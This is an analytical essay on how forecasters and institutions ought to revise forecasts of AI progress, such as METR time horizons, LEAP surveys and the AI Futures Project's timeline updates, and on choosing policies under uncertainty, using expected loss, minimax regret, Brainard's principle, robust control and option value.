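An outdated starting point is the easiest fault to fix. The LEAP experts' forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 fits a doubling every seven months from the 1.5-hour baseline the Forecasting Research Institute gave them. The same growth rate gives 6.7 hours if it starts from the 3.1 hours that METR published during the survey. So an expert should nearly double their forecast even if their view of the pace of progress hasn't changed.

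If a forecast missed only by chance, the next one doesn't need to change. AI progress comes in jumps because companies release models one at a time, and some releases will land well above any sensible trend line. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two coding models that were far better than its author expected. The author counted this as only a small reason to revise, since some variation is normal. The next models also beat expectations, which was a much stronger reason to revise.

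Checking indicators that don't share the same noise also helps. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also looked at revenue and the productivity of AI researchers after one strong Anthropic model, Mythos, seemed to break the trend in benchmark scores. Revenue was accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

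Forecasters who extend the wrong trend need to change the growth rate they assume. By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped using a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

One wrong trend inside a larger model can spoil an otherwise good forecast. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's "biological anchors" model, an older attempt to forecast AI from the amount of computation needed to train it. Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, a figure taken mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task. They improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

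The hardest fault to repair in a forecast is leaving out a process, because adjusting the existing inputs won't fix it. The obvious candidate is AI R&D acceleration, the extra speed that comes from AI doing part of the research. A forecaster who extends a steady trend assumes that this extra speed won't grow, and will have little data to estimate it from when it does.

The pattern of forecast errors over time gives some clue to their cause. If errors are measured in doublings, a wrong starting point produces an error that stays the same size, a wrong growth rate produces one that grows steadily, and leaving out a feedback loop produces one that grows faster and faster. The last two look alike for the first year or so.

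### Choosing between two trends

Suppose an institution gives a 70% probability to a slow model, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months (about 1.7 times a year), and 30% to a fast model, in which it doubles every four months (three times a year). Under each model, it expects the actual number of doublings in a year to follow a bell curve around the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

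The horizon then doubles 2.8 times in a year. This is close to the 2025 rate of 2.7 doublings a year, or one about every 135 days, according to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

To revise the weights, the institution needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result was under the fast model than under the slow one. For a bell curve, the probability density at a distance *d* from the centre is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation. The result was 0.2 doublings from the fast prediction and 1.09 from the slow one, so the exponents are −0.08 and −2.36. The ratio is exp(2.36 − 0.08), or about 9.8.

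Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds on the fast model were 30 to 70, or 0.43, so the new odds are 0.43 × 9.8 = 4.2, a probability of about 81%.

The institution's average forecast for the next year rises from 2.1 doublings to 2.75, or from roughly fourfold growth to nearly sevenfold.

The range of the forecast gets slightly narrower. Its variance is the sum of the noise, which is 0.25, and the disagreement between the models, which is *w*(1 − *w*) times the squared gap between their predictions, where *w* is the weight on either one. The disagreement falls from 0.35 to 0.26 because the weights have moved from 70/30 to 19/81, and this lowers the overall standard deviation from 0.77 doublings to 0.71. Although its forecast missed, the institution has good reason to be a little more confident than before, because one of its models did well.

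This doesn't always happen. A result of 2.5 doublings would have left the two models almost level, at 53% and 47%, and the range slightly wider than at the start.

The size of the update also depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the standard deviation were one doubling instead of half a doubling, the same result would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the probability of the fast model would rise from 30% to 43%. METR's error bars for individual models are wide, so an institution that ignores them will revise too much.

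### When neither model fits

Suppose the horizon doubles five times in the year, or once every 2.4 months. The likelihood ratio in favour of the fast model is about 800,000, and Bayes' rule gives that model a probability of more than 99.999%. The institution's new forecast is three doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It is now far more certain about the next result, even though this one was the most surprising it has seen.

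That can't be right, because even under the fast model, a result this high had only about a 1 in 32,000 chance (15 bits of surprise). Bayes' rule compares only the models on the institution's list, so if all of them are bad, it just selects the least bad one.

One remedy is to admit that the size of the noise was itself a guess. The usual way to do this treats the old estimate of the standard deviation, *s*, as if it rested on *n* earlier observations. After a new miss of size *m*, the estimate becomes

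*s*² (new) = (*n* × *s*² (old) + *m*²) / (*n* + 1)

The estimated variance therefore grows with the square of the miss. If the old standard deviation of 0.5 doublings counts as four years of data, a miss of two doublings raises the variance from 0.25 to (4 × 0.25 + 4)/5 = 1, which doubles the standard deviation. A miss smaller than the old standard deviation would have reduced it.

The miss greatly widens the range a planner should consider. With an allowance for the uncertain spread, the fast model's 90% range for the next year's growth was roughly fourfold to 17-fold before the miss and is twofold to 32-fold after it. The central forecast should also move, from three doublings to 3.4 if the original prediction also counts as much as four years of data.

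Unexpectedly fast progress lowers the bottom of the range because the institution has learned that it doesn't understand what drives the time horizon, and a process it doesn't understand could also stall. The range widens equally in both directions because the forecast assumes a bell curve, but an institution can overrule that assumption. If there is good evidence that the process it missed is a feedback loop, most of the widening should be upwards.

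Another remedy is to keep some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the institution had given 5% to a vague third model, centred on 2.4 doublings with a standard deviation of 2, and split the rest 70/30 between the first two models as before. After a year with 2.8 doublings, the vague model's probability would fall to 3.6%. After a year with five, it would rise to 98%, and the forecast would become very wide.

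Both remedies imply that, after a surprise, an institution should shift towards a model that gave the result a reasonable probability, or widen its forecast range if no model did.

For time horizons, a shift still seems to be enough. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year, which is well within the fast model's range.

### Runs of misses in the same direction

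A forecaster who knows that the next revision will be upwards should revise now. Under the rules of probability, today's forecast should equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 20% and is waiting for a report. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the report will raise her forecast to 50%, and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, the same as her current forecast. If it came to 30%, she should change her forecast to 30% now.

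In this example, the forecaster can expect the figure to fall three times out of four, but a rise is three times as large as a fall. So a string of small revisions in one direction isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Someone forecasting a sudden breakthrough may reasonably lower the probability a little each month that passes without one.

The same arithmetic means that a forecaster must sometimes revise because something did not happen. Greenblatt had thought that AI might progress very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Greenblatt therefore lowered the probability of full automation of AI research before 2028, since very fast progress would have raised it. This revision was right on the evidence available then, though it looks like a move in the wrong direction given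 what followed in 2026.

Misses are easier to judge than revisions. A good median forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. If a forecaster makes five such forecasts, each after learning the previous result, the chance that all five are too low is 1 in 32. This holds even if the same cause raised all five results, because the forecaster had four chances to notice it.

A long run of misses in one direction therefore shows that something is wrong with how the forecaster learns, not only with the latest forecast. Todd's compromise between two trends shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rate is three doublings a year and the forecaster starts at 1.7. If the forecaster moves halfway to the latest result each time, each revision is sensible but too small, and the successive misses are 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3 doublings, all in the same direction.

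A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction can correct for it by giving new results more weight, or by adding the average of the recent misses to the next forecast. Someone who has been half a doubling too low three years running should probably add half a doubling. But two or three misses are weak evidence of bias, especially if people noticed the forecaster because of them. Among 100 calibrated forecasters, about 12 will be too low three times in a row by chance.

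### One surprise counted several times

A forecaster can also easily revise too much by counting the same surprise more than once, for example when a new model does unexpectedly well on several benchmarks that measure much the same ability.

If *n* results are equally noisy and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, together they are as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. Five benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are as informative as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones.

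In the example with two trends, suppose that five benchmarks each showed 2.8 doublings. An institution that treated them as independent would raise the likelihood ratio of 9.8 to the fifth power, get about 88,000, and become practically certain of the fast model. With the correction, the ratio is about 15, and the fast model's probability is 87%, up from 81% after a single benchmark.

Forecasters also tend to revise their opinions together. If four of them bring their dates forward in the same fortnight because they all read the same report, their revisions amount to one piece of new evidence for a ministry.

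### LEAP's small revision

LEAP asked its members in the summer of 2025, and again in spring 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered on a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average.

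The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. The experts' revision looks small given that, during that time, AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and beat the panel's forecasts in mathematics and programming.

It may have been reasonable for the experts to change their forecasts of AI's impact in 2040 so little, because most of the surprises were about test scores. An expert could be wrong about how soon AI would solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about how slowly hospitals will adopt it. Their forecasts were also high to begin with. An average near 8 means they expected AI to matter about as much as electricity.

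The average also hides large changes in individual forecasts. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. These opposite moves came after nine months in which most of the news pointed one way, which suggests that many of them hold their views on this question loosely, so a planner should treat 8.06 as a very rough number.

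The experts still expected artificial general intelligence to take a long time. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, they put the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The panel's next answers to the question will help show whether the experts moved far enough. If the average rises by a similar amount each time, the experts are revising too slowly. The spring survey came before the autumn mathematics results and the November report on Anthropic, so it does not show how the experts reacted to either.

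### The AI Futures Project's large revision

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often and in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in the project's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The project had already replaced the scenario's forecasting model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

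The next revision instead moved the forecast earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. At four months per doubling, the second change brings the date forward by about six months, which is a large shift to base on an impression of one model.

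By August the project had three ways to estimate the date: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that all three gave basically the same answer with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, so the estimates were not really independent. The forecasters acknowledge in a note that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

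The other two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, allowed for the model being wrong. Halstead, for example, cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Both thought unknown errors were a reason to expect later dates. Lifland had made the same adjustment to the project's previous model and was glad he had. Less than three months later, the model turned out to be badly wrong in the other direction.

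METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it used to, with roughly 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026, so the surprise was more than 4.6 bits.

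They then estimated when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
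| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising research speed-up per point on an index of benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

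The last method is brute-force Bayesian updating. The forecasters discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate, then checked when the milestone arrived in the rest. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 would have had a speed-up as large as the new estimate.

This has the same problem as the year with five doublings. The surviving runs come from the extreme edge of a model that has just failed, where nobody has tested its behavior. The result was also unstable, since the predicted dates became later when the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They were right not to rely on this method alone. But several of the simpler methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is less reassuring than it looks in the table, much like the agreement in August.

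Keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration, from all causes, were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that AI is speeding up research this much. To raise that to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. If METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 43%. If the 5% were 20%, the probability would rise to only 16%.

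Outsiders can't easily judge the false alarm rate. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the public version of the report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, as well as METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible. Lifland and colleagues say the report was the biggest reason for their revision, though they had others.

They also tried to work out why their model had failed, considering both wrong inputs and faults in its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One input may have been far too low. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers about twice as fast, although Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in April. Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because research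 also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find.

Until the forecasters know why the model failed, they have a stronger case for widening their range than for moving its centre. They widened the range and moved the centre considerably. They moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, and they now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

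### Did people revise too much in November?

Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

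Patel also relied on the METR report, but had a separate argument from mathematics. AI is now very good at solving well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. It has shown much less ability to ask important new questions, which limits its value to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies mostly care whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they can test that directly.

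People who expected AI to advance fastest where answers are easy to check were right about mathematics, which is a reason to give their view more weight. How much this implies about AI research depends on how similar that work is to mathematics. Checking a proof by computer costs little, but testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

After writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli had second thoughts and argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, since this is sensible when AI makes them more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

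Tadepalli also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them before it gave up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI asked what they would give up to use its newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which was already useful. The answers therefore leave out the gain from GPT-5.2 itself, so the full gain must be larger.

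In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the November revisions went in the right direction but that some people overreacted, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks that many of those who changed their minds were only catching up, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. If so, people made large revisions in November because they had failed to make a series of smaller ones earlier.

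### The case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to take much longer. His median date was 2040 in a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, transcribed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gave about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

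They disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could repeatedly improve its own software, with roughly the same chips and data, and make many years of progress in a few months. Erdil thinks the loop would soon run short of computing power. Researchers need it to test ideas, and many improvements only work at large scale, so a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

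Erdil (2025) set out the longer argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, starting with revenue. People around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely, so AI that could do all of it should bring in about that much. If the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

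Erdil also expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on more of what people do. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at long tasks with many steps. The human brain evolved to do some things very efficiently, and AI will learn to do these cheaply last. Automating all remote work might therefore take at least as much computing power as all human brains provide. Erdil expected that much to be affordable in about 20 years.

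Some of this argument has held up poorly. AI companies' revenue has not slowed since April 2025. Erdil also argued that automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general, but METR's findings are evidence against that.

Tadepalli points out that the METR report is about AI speeding up AI research, while many people who forecast late dates doubt the next step, from excellent AI researchers to AI that can do everything. Both sides could have expected a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026. The likelihood ratio for that part of the dispute is therefore close to 1, and Erdil has little reason to change his mind about it.

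Erdil has nevertheless raised the probability of a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. In April 2025, Erdil's median date for the automation of all remote work was around 2045, and Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration from software alone over the next decade. Erdil now gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. The two questions differ slightly, but the probability per year has risen at least threefold.

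The remaining gap is smaller than it looks from the dates. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). In the example with two trends, a single year of data had a ratio of 9.8.

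## When should a changed forecast change the plan?

A new forecast should change an institution's plan only if it makes a different plan better than the current one. That depends on how far the probabilities have moved and on how much each plan would lose in each possible future.

### A worked example

Suppose an institution planned for slow AI progress and was then surprised. It can keep the plan, slow down, or reallocate money and staff. The losses below are invented, and could be measured in millions of dollars or anything else the institution cares about.

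| Choice | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 40 | 30 |
| Reallocate | 60 | 10 |

Slowing down is the precaution that protects best against fast progress, but it also sacrifices the most if progress turns out to be slow. Reallocating sacrifices less, though it gives less protection.

The standard approach is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the loss in each future by its probability and adding the results. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the expected losses are 100*p* for keeping the plan, 10 + 50*p* for reallocating and 30 + 10*p* for slowing down. The first two are equal when *p* is 20%, and the last two when *p* is 50%. So the institution should keep its plan if *p* is below 20%, reallocate if it is between 20% and 50%, and slow down if it is above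 50%.

| Probability of fast progress | Keep the plan | Reallocate | Slow down | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 31 | Keep the plan |
| 15% | 15 | 17.5 | 31.5 | Keep the plan |
| 25% | 25 | 22.5 | 32.5 | Reallocate |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 35 | Reallocate or slow down |
| 80% | 80 | 50 | 38 | Slow down |

If the probability rises from 10% to 15%, the institution should do nothing, because the alternatives are still worse even though its expected loss has grown by half. A rise from 15% to 25% changes the best choice, but switching lowers the expected loss by only 2.5. Mistakes near a threshold add little to the expected loss, while keeping the old plan at 80% makes it 42 higher than it needs to be.

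The institution therefore doesn't need a precise probability. Two forecasters who put the chance of a rapid acceleration at 25% and 45% disagree a lot about AI, but given these losses, both should reallocate. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo does affect the decision. Erdil's 20% would leave him undecided between keeping the plan and reallocating, while Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, would slow down.

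Whether a plan changes can also depend on the quality of the evidence. In the earlier example with two trends, one year of data raised the probability of the fast model from 30% to 81%, which would be enough for the institution to switch from reallocating to slowing down. With noisier measurements, the probability rose only to 43%, and the institution would keep reallocating.

A surprise can also change the losses. If keeping the plan in a fast future would lose 200 instead of 100, the institution should reallocate once the probability of that future passes about 7%. A regulator might learn from a new model that AI-assisted attacks would do twice the damage it had assumed, which would be a good reason to change its plan even if its forecast of the pace of progress stayed the same.

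### What more information is worth

If the fast future has a 50% chance, the institution's best choice has an expected loss of 35. If the institution knew which future was coming, it would slow down in the fast one and keep its plan in the slow one. It would then lose 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. Perfect information is therefore worth 15, and the institution should never pay more than that for a forecast. At 10% or 80%, perfect information is worth only 6, because the institution is already fairly sure what to do.

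Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever future is coming. An institution that starts at 50% would move to either 80% or 20%, with expected losses of 38 or 20 respectively. The average is 29, so the study is worth 6. If the institution starts at 10%, the study is worth only 1.4.

If the institution starts from a probability of 5%, the study is worth nothing, because even a result pointing to fast progress would raise the probability only to 17%, and the institution would still keep its plan. A ministry can do the same check before it commissions a forecast by writing down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should spend the money on something else.

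### Choosing without probabilities

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which models or probabilities apply. Two well-known decision rules do not require probabilities.

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended worst-case choice for such situations. It means picking the plan whose loss in its worst future is smallest. Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret, which applies the same rule to regret instead of loss. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and that of the best plan for that future. In the fast future, the best plan loses 40 and reallocating loses 60, so reallocating has a regret of 20.

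| Choice | Regret if progress is fast | Regret if progress is slow | Largest regret | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Slow down | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Reallocate | 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

An institution that minimises its worst loss slows down. One that minimises its largest regret reallocates.

Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss can lead to very large losses. If slowing down lost 59 in the slow future instead of 30, an institution that followed this rule would still slow down, because reallocating can lose 60. It would do so even if everyone involved thought slow progress was almost certain.

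In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, the economist Barlevy defends the rule against the charge that it tailors plans to unlikely futures. Without probabilities, nobody can say that the worst future is unlikely. A plan that does best in the worst future will often also do well in similar futures.

Other critics, including the economist Christopher Sims, think decision-makers should choose some probabilities anyway and minimise expected loss. Otherwise they can break the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer the same action whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before finding out. Barlevy replies that many people don't want to choose this way. In experiments, most prefer a lottery with known odds to one with the same prizes and unknown odds, and their choices don't fit any single set of probabilities. This is a reasonable defence of how people choose for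 themselves, but it is weaker for a regulator, whose discomfort with unknown odds is a poor reason to impose burdens on other people.

Another fault of minimax regret is that adding a plan the institution would reject can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, stopping altogether, which loses nothing if progress is fast and 90 if it is slow. The lowest possible loss in the fast future is now zero, so the regrets there rise to 100 for keeping the plan, 60 for reallocating and 40 for slowing down. The largest regret from stopping is 90, so the institution rejects it, but it should now slow down instead of reallocating.

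Institutions usually have some forecasts of AI progress, even if poor ones, so they can use these rules as a check on expected loss. If all the methods lead to the same plan, institutions don't yet need to settle the dispute about probabilities. If the methods lead to different plans, the thresholds show what people would have to believe to prefer each one. With the original losses, someone who wants to slow down when the chance of fast progress is 30% must either think the table understates the harm or care more about the worst outcome than the average.

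### How large should the response be?

The table treats each response as all or nothing, but an institution usually also has to decide how much to do. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that doubt about how well a policy works is a reason to use less of it.

Suppose a government wants security teams to have ten weeks with a new AI model before its public release. Each required stage of review adds two weeks on average, so five stages seem right. But the time per stage has a standard deviation of one week, and the same office runs every stage, so if one is slow they will all be slow. Too long a delay also does harm, because it keeps a useful model from the public. Suppose the loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and ten weeks.

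In general, let *y*\* be the target, and let each unit of the policy have an effect with mean *a* and variance *s*². If the institution uses *r* units, and outside shocks add a variance of *v*, the expected squared miss is

(*y*\* − *ar*)² + *s*²*r*² + *v*

The first term is the average shortfall, which a larger dose reduces. The second is the unpredictability that the policy itself creates, which grows with the square of the dose. The best compromise is

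*r* = *a* × *y*\* / (*a*² + *s*²)

For the government, this gives 2 × 10 / (4 + 1) = 4 stages. Using four stages instead of five reduces the expected delay to only eight weeks, but it also lowers the expected squared miss from 25 to 20. If the standard deviation were two weeks, as large as the average effect, the best number of stages would be 2.5, half of the original five.

The variance of outside shocks, *v*, doesn't appear in the formula for the dose. For example, the company's own launch might slip by an unknown number of weeks, which makes the total delay harder to predict, but by the same amount whether the government requires four stages or five.

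Uncertainty about how fast AI will progress is mostly like uncertainty about an outside shock, which differs from uncertainty about whether a policy such as a pause or a rule will work. A surprise that widens an institution's range of forecasts is therefore no reason to respond timidly, unless the institution also learns that it doesn't understand how its policies work.

This assumes that the two kinds of doubt are unrelated. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) points out that a correlation between them can change the result. If a rule works worst in the futures where it is most needed, the best dose is smaller still.

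Central bankers have taken Brainard's principle seriously. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared monetary policy to a medicine of uncertain strength, which a doctor would start at a somewhat lower dose (quoted by the Banque de France). Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, sees the same reasoning in the late 1990s, when an earlier chair, Alan Greenspan, suspected that new technology would let the economy grow fast without inflation. Greenspan kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. They raised rates only once between 1996 and 1998, while inflation fell and the economy added 9.3 million jobs. Waiting worked that time, but Greenspan's guess about technology also turned out to be good.

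The principle is less convincing when doing too little is much worse than doing too much. If the target is a ten-week delay, the squared loss treats eight weeks as just as bad as twelve. But if falling two weeks short could let attackers shut down hospitals, the government might want more than five stages, even though it is unsure how long they take.

### When doubt calls for a stronger response

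Brainard knew that doubt doesn't always favour caution. One exception is doubt about how long a problem will last. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) found that a central bank that is unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more strongly. In that model, the more inflation the bank leaves in place, the less certain it is about future inflation, so a strong response makes the future easier to predict. When the doubt is about a policy's effect, a stronger response adds uncertainty instead.

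When AI progress runs ahead of forecast, the extra speed may fade or persist. Suppose either 50% or 90% of it carries over from each year to the next, with equal probability, and an institution must decide now what share to plan for. If it plans for the average, 70%, it will be wrong by 20 percentage points in either case.

But the two errors are not equally costly. If 90% carries over, the excesses last longer and pile up, so the institution applies its error to larger numbers. The typical squared excess is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*²), where *k* is the share that carries over. This is about 5.3 when *k* is 90% and 1.3 when it is 50%. To minimise the expected squared error, the institution should weight the two cases accordingly, which gives

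(1.3 × 50% + 5.3 × 90%) / (1.3 + 5.3) = 82%

A worst-case planner would choose 77%. As Barlevy shows for a similar model, both methods favour a stronger response than the average would suggest.

Economists disagree about how general this result is. In Söderström's model, the central bank responds more strongly only if it cares about output as well as inflation. Roger Craine had earlier found a stronger response with a single target. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to an assumption about how persistence and inflation shocks are correlated. Still, *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) gives similar advice for the years after the pandemic, recommending that central banks accept a modest loss to guard against a long period of inflation away from target.

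Robust control, a method that economists borrowed from engineering, can also favour a stronger response. The planner starts with one model but fears that it is somewhat wrong, and so chooses the plan that does best in the worst case among all models close to the original. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) measures closeness by relative entropy, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, that someone relying on the original model would experience if the alternative were true.

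Suppose the original forecast in the worked table gives fast progress a 15% chance, and the planner allows for errors of up to 0.1 bits. The planner then has to consider probabilities up to about 30%. Every plan does worse as fast progress becomes more likely, so the planner should act as if the probability were 30% and reallocate. With an allowance of 0.5 bits, the highest probability is just above 50%, and the planner should slow down. With no limit on the allowance, this method is the same as worst-case choice.

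The record of past forecasts gives some guidance on how much error to allow for. If each outcome provides about 0.1 bits of evidence, it would typically take about 32 unrelated outcomes for the evidence to favour 30% over 15% by a factor of ten. Few AI forecasters have a record that long, so an institution that relies on a forecast of 15% can rarely rule out 30%.

However, Barlevy finds that robust control can lead to even more caution when applied to Brainard's own problem, where the policy's effect is uncertain. Suppose the government knows only that each stage of review adds between one and four weeks. It gets the best worst case by dividing its 10-week target by the middle of the range, 2.5 weeks, which gives 4 stages. If a stage might shorten the delay, perhaps by prompting the company to launch early abroad, the government should require none.

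The switch is implausibly abrupt. The method recommends four stages if the range runs from just above zero to five weeks, and none if it starts just below zero. Near that point, the two plans have almost the same worst-case loss, but their results differ greatly in most other cases. An institution close to such a point should ignore the worst case and compare the plans' results across the rest of the range.

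Studies of monetary policy also give mixed answers. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Stock, 2000) reports that robust policies are more aggressive in most cases but not all, and depend strongly on how the economist describes the uncertainty. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen find that protecting against errors of an unknown kind calls for a more aggressive policy, while protecting against the worst errors about how the economy changes over time calls for a less aggressive one. Great uncertainty can therefore justify caution or boldness only once someone has specified what the uncertainty is about.

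### When it pays to wait

An institution can also postpone its choice. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, keeping that choice open has what economists call option value, even for an owner who cares only about average results.

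Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the firm should wait even though it could expect to profit from building now.

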